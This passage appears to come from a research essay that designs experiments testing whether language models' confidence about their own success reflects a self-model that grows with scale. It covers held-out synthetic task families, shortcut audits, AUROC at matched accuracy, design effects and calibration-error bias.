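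Post-training has to be the same across model sizes because it can change results a lot even when size is fixed. On *OMEGA*, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems by Sun, Hu and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) scored 43.1 after learning from example answers and 53.4 in its final version. Even the same recipe can affect sizes differently. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), one choice of training examples beat another by 11.6 points in a 4-billion-parameter model but by only 1.3 points in a 14-billion-parameter one. So the experimenters should also test the base models and, ideally, a second post-training recipe.

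### Writing the families and holding them out

A task family is the set of tasks that one generator program produces, such as chains of one invented operator or sums under one altered rule of arithmetic. The experimenters might create 70 families, use 20 to develop the prompts and train the model's confidence estimates, and keep 50 for the final test. Holding out whole families, like holding out whole topics, prevents memorised success rates from helping the model on the final test.

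Families that share a rule belong on the same side of the split even if their names differ, so ZENT and XOR count as one family. Some overlaps are harder to see. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a programming language for Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They argue that these tasks are new to language models because the syntax is new, the puzzles are their own, and the game's original solutions survived only as images. But they also note that the game's logic resembles finite automata, a textbook topic.

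Their training results suggest a more objective check. They wanted a model to learn puzzles about finding a colour sequence somewhere on the tape. Training it first to match repeated colour patterns led to near-complete mastery, while training it first to read the colours as binary numbers did not, although the two tasks were about equally hard. So pattern matching and sequence finding should count as one family. The experimenters could check all 70 families this way by training a small spare model on each one and testing it on the rest. They would then group families where training on one improves results on another, and randomly assign whole groups to either side of the split.

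It is easier to keep test questions out of a model's training than to keep out whole task families. If the program generates the questions from a secret random seed after the models have finished training, no model can have seen them, but a model may have trained on other questions from the same templates. OMEGA has been public since June 2025, and *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* used some of its out-of-distribution problems for training and others for testing. The better of two models solved 45.4% of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those problems were new but came from the same pool as some of the training problems, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar families.

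### Checking each family for shortcuts

Before testing any model on a family, the experimenters should run some simple programs on it. One always gives the most common answer, another uses only the last input, and another replaces the new rule with the nearest familiar one. If any of them scores well above chance, the family needs to be revised. On BLIF chains with random inputs, for example, a program that always gives the same answer can score 98%. Using equal numbers of each answer prevents this, but the false chains must then include near misses, such as a chain with one wrong input. Otherwise, a superficial check of the inputs would be enough to answer correctly. Families whose answer is a whole string or grid are better still, because guessing almost never works.

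*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) contains the most thorough audit so far. Its models had to infer a short program, built from a set of 119 basic operations on grids of numbers, from three examples of its input and output. Some two-step programs are equivalent to a single operation. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Ma and Anand therefore compared each program's behaviour with that of every one-step program and a sample of longer ones, and discarded those that had a shorter equivalent.

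The examples in the prompt can also allow a shortcut. If every example grid is symmetrical, nobody can tell whether the program includes a flip. Ma and Anand ran each program on 29 awkward grids and chose the three examples that ruled out the most one-step explanations. After training on 100 irreducible two-step programs with examples chosen this way, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of new two-step tasks at least once in 64 attempts. It solved 6.9% when the training examples were chosen carelessly, and at most about 1% when the training programs were reducible. Even in the cleanest set, a shorter program fitted the examples in 6% of tasks.

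A language model can also use shortcuts to set its confidence, such as reporting lower confidence for longer prompts. The experimenters should therefore fit a simple statistical model that predicts success from prompt length, number of steps and task family, and check whether adding the language model's confidence improves the predictions.

### Harder instances, combined skills and new strategies

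Some held-out tasks are further from training than others. OMEGA provides a way to grade this distance, with 40 problem generators in six areas of mathematics and three ways for test problems to differ from the training problems:

| What changes | Training problem | Test problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instance is harder | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count them in a 12-sided polygon |
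| Two skills combine | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| The usual strategy fails | Solve −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0 | Solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 |

In the last row, the trained method is to list the fractions that could be roots and try each one. This solves the training problem, whose roots are 5, 3 and −4/9, but none of the candidates solves the test problem. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the test problem into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵.

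Sun, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models on 1,000 problems at a time. According to Dziri (2025), in an announcement also titled *OMEGA*, accuracy rose by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder ones. On problems that required combining skills, it usually rose by less than 6 points. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy often stayed at 0%, and in one case it fell from 70% to about 40% as training reinforced the familiar method. The one notable gain in this last group, 10 points, came from simple variants on which the old method still worked, so these tasks need auditing too.

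Later results agree with earlier ones about new strategies but not about combining skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. It passed 70% to 85% of tasks at the training difficulty, 50% to 75% one level up, 15% to 50% two levels up, and under 10% at the hardest level. It also passed 60% to 70% of tasks that combined two separately learned features, up from almost none. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that combining skills is easier in code because a program can merge separate modules. The model's pass rate stayed near zero on tasks with qualitatively new dynamics.

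How far a combined task is from familiar ones also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems together only if its earlier training on examples had included two-part chains. Ma and Anand found that practice could matter more than size. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 250 two-step programs solved 29.6% of new two-step tasks, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 100 solved 25.4%. So models of different sizes need the same practice at combining skills, or the comparison can't separate the effect of practice from that of scale.

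The experimenters could run similarly graded tests of confidence by training each model to state its confidence on DREM chains of one to four steps, then testing it on longer chains, on chains that mix DREM with another operator, and on chains of 500 steps. Working through 500 steps is error-prone, but counting the false inputs also gives the answer. A model that knows its own abilities should therefore be confident at that length only if it switches to counting. These tests would supplement the 50 held-out families, on which the model has had no confidence training.

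### What to record for each question

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend using several metrics, because an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look like a sudden new ability. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 35% to 90%. They also recommend registering hypotheses and analyses in advance, so the experimenters should use the 20 development families to settle the prompts, reply limits, grading program and main comparison, and publish them before the final test.

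Each model then does the following for each question:

1. It states the chance that it will answer correctly, in a conversation of its own and with no room to work out the answer.
2. It answers eight times, with its normal settings and a generous length limit.
3. It sees each answer in a new conversation and states the chance that it is right.
4. It sees all eight answers in random order and picks one.

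The peer does the same and also judges the first model's answers. Each model gives 18 replies per question, so ten models and 2,000 questions produce 360,000 replies, plus those of the peers.

Eight answers per question is a reasonable compromise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses an example with questions evenly spread in difficulty to show how repeated answers reduce the variance of an average score. By the same formula, eight answers per question reduce the variance by 58% compared with one answer, and no number of answers could reduce it by more than 67%.

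A program should do the grading, since small grading errors can create a false trend. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared how efficiently four models' confidence used the available information, and at first reported that the more accurate models did worse. But the automatic grader turned out to have a bias related to answer length. After this was corrected, the trend weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other.

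### Comparing sizes at equal accuracy

As *The future of metacognition research* points out, AUROC depends on how well the subject performs the task, so a larger model could get a different AUROC just because the questions are easier for it. Psychologists sometimes use the M-ratio instead, which compares the information in someone's confidence with the information they had for the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends it for AI but notes that recent work has challenged the claim that the ratio is independent of performance. Matching models on accuracy is simpler, and it is easy with generated tasks because the test designer can make the problems longer or more complicated to lower a strong model's accuracy.

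Equal average accuracy isn't enough, though. Suppose a model knows its exact chance of success on every question and states it before answering. Its AUROC still depends on how those chances are spread:

| Chance of success on each question | Average accuracy | Highest possible AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% on all | 60% | 0.50 |
| 80% on half, 40% on half | 60% | 0.71 |
| 100% on half, 20% on half | 60% | 0.92 |

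If a larger model tends to be either reliably right or reliably wrong, its AUROC will be higher than a smaller model's, even if both have perfect self-knowledge. Experimenters should therefore match the whole spread of success rates across models.

Researchers also can't use the same answers to choose questions and to measure performance. A model that gets a question right four times out of eight may have a true success rate of 70% on it and have scored lower by chance. Using four of the answers to choose questions and the other four to measure performance avoids this problem. In each family, the main comparison would give each model size problems at the difficulty level where it succeeds about 60% of the time. Since the larger models would then face longer problems, a second comparison should use identical questions that both models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong.

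### Why the number of families matters most

Two questions from the same family are partly the same test. If a model misreads an operator's definition, it may fail on every chain that uses it. The design effect measures how much information this overlap costs. With k families of m questions each, and a correlation of ρ between results within a family,

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

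With 10 families of 200 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. The 2,000 questions then carry as much information as about 96 unrelated ones. Here are four ways to divide 2,000 questions, with the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 60%:

| Families | Questions per family | Design effect | Effective questions | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
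| 10 | 200 | 20.9 | 96 | ±9.8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 10.9 | 183 | ±7.1 points |
| 50 | 40 | 4.9 | 408 | ±4.8 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2.9 | 690 | ±3.7 points |

Adding questions to the same families soon helps very little, because the effective number of questions approaches k/ρ as m grows. If ρ is 0.1, ten families provide no more information than 100 unrelated questions, even with a million questions in each family.

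The loss is large in real benchmarks. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) has 5,180 questions about industrial equipment, generated from 118 rules. It reports a correlation of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule, which would leave only about 130 effective questions. That correlation seems too high. At 75% accuracy, it would mean that models get nearly all or nearly none of the questions about each rule right, with a standard deviation of about 41 points between rules. The reported standard deviation averages 22 points, which implies a correlation of 0.2 to 0.25 and roughly 450 to 550 effective questions, still only about a tenth of the total.

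Fifty families is also close to a common statistical minimum. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the point below which the usual corrections for grouped data become unreliable. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, with small samples of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that models the groups gave reliable uncertainty intervals.

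A test with 50 families would detect only a fairly large effect of scale. A model's own-confidence advantage is how much better its own confidence predicts its successes than its peer's confidence does, measured as the difference in AUROC within each family. Suppose the growth in this advantage from the smallest model to the largest has a standard deviation of 0.1 between families. The average growth would then have to be about 0.04 for a test with 50 families to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 0.09 with ten families. The advantages found so far for single models were about 0.01 to 0.03. An 80% chance of detecting average growth of 0.03 would take about 90 families, and growth of 0.01 would take nearly 800.

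### Why ECE should not be the main measure

ECE tends to come out too high in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with 60% confidence, it will rarely get exactly 12 right, and ECE counts every deviation as an error. For N answers in M equal bins with a success rate of about p in each, a perfectly calibrated model's ECE will average roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,M\,p\,(1-p)}{\pi N}}$$

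With 200 answers in ten bins, sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an average measured calibration error of about 0.087 at 60% accuracy and 0.054 at 90%. A series of perfectly calibrated models would therefore seem to become better calibrated as they became more accurate. With 2,000 unrelated answers, the errors fall to about 0.028 and 0.017.

In simulations, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2020) found that the bias in estimated calibration error is worst for perfectly calibrated models and matters less when calibration is poor. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a model's average expected calibration error was 0.263 in samples of 50 questions and 0.240 in samples of 500. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that the bias can differ between models and proposes an estimate that subtracts it.

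Even with a large sample, a model can get a low ECE because its average confidence happens to match its accuracy. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) found this with a very small network. The experimenters should still report ECE, because calibration on unfamiliar tasks is one of the three criteria. They should use the corrected estimate, bins with equal numbers of answers, and the same number of answers for every model.

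### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations are fixed confidence, a sense of which questions are hard for all models, and a sense of how consistent one's own answers are. Consistency is a narrow kind of self-knowledge, so it gets a column of its own:

| Measurement | Fixed confidence | Shared difficulty | Answer consistency | Self-model that grows with scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
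| AUROC at matched accuracy | About 0.5 at every size | Above 0.5; may rise with size | Above 0.5; falls if more errors are consistent | Rises with size |
| Advantage over another model's confidence | None | None at any size | Some, where the models are unsure about different questions | Grows with size |
| Confidence on consistently wrong answers | Same as on right answers | Low only if other models also fail | As high as on consistently right answers | Lower than on consistently right answers, with a gap that widens with size |
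| Gain from self-selection | None | None, since all the answers are to the same question | No more than from picking the commonest answer | More than from picking the commonest answer, and growing |
| Confidence as operator chains lengthen | Flat | Falls in the same way for every model | Falls where the model's answers start to vary | Follows each model's own accuracy, including odd dips |

The advantage over another model's confidence is the most important row, because only information specific to the tested model can produce it. The row on consistently wrong answers distinguishes a broader self-model from a sense of how consistent the model's answers are. Self-selection is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model gains more than its peer does when both choose among the same answers.

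The results would strongly support the claim that scaling produces a general self-model if the own-confidence advantage grew with model size on the held-out families, the confidence interval for that growth excluded zero, and AUROC also rose at matched success rates. Both increases would have to appear in the confidence models state before answering. Larger models would also have to be less confident in their consistent errors than in their consistent successes. The pattern should appear in both copies of each size, and on tasks that combine skills as well as those with longer chains.

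If AUROC rose but the advantage didn't, the claim would be weaker, because larger models would only be getting better at judging difficulty. A flat advantage counts as evidence against the claim only if the interval for its growth excludes any increase large enough to matter. With 50 families and the spread assumed above, an estimate of zero growth would have an interval of about ±0.028, which just excludes growth of 0.03. An advantage that grew on the development families but not on the held-out ones would also count against generality.

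Several outcomes would leave the claim open. The interval might include both zero and a substantial gain. Confidence ratings might improve only when given after answering, which would suggest better checking of answers but no better prediction of success beforehand. The effect might also appear under one post-training recipe and not another, in which case size alone couldn't explain it.

### The objection that some shortcut always remains

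No test can exclude every shortcut, because any finite set of results is consistent with some rule that works only on that set. But many of the remaining shortcuts would have to let a model predict its own successes on unfamiliar tasks better than its peer's confidence does, and keep it from being confident in errors it makes consistently. A shortcut that did both would be a self-model, whatever its mechanism.

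The objection still applies to a shortcut that happens to work on the families tested but fails elsewhere. Testing more families makes such a coincidence less likely. A shortcut that works on 90% of all families has a 35% chance of working on all ten randomly chosen families, but only a 0.5% chance of working on all 50. If the advantage appeared in all 50, the experimenters could be 95% confident that it holds in at least about 94% of families written by the same method.

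Researchers could also plant a weakness that no general shortcut would predict. For example, they could train a copy of each model to give consistently wrong answers to seven-step chains of one operator, without including any description of its abilities in the training data. Neither the difficulty of the question nor the consistency of the answers would reveal the weakness. If the copy's confidence dropped at seven steps and recovered at eight, while the original's didn't, the drop would have to come from information about the copy itself. Repeating the test at every model size would show whether larger models' confidence reflects such a change more accurately.

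The results apply only to the kinds of task that the generators can produce. Success on invented operators and grids wouldn't show that a model can detect its own errors in judging a legal argument, because a program can't define that task completely or grade it exactly.
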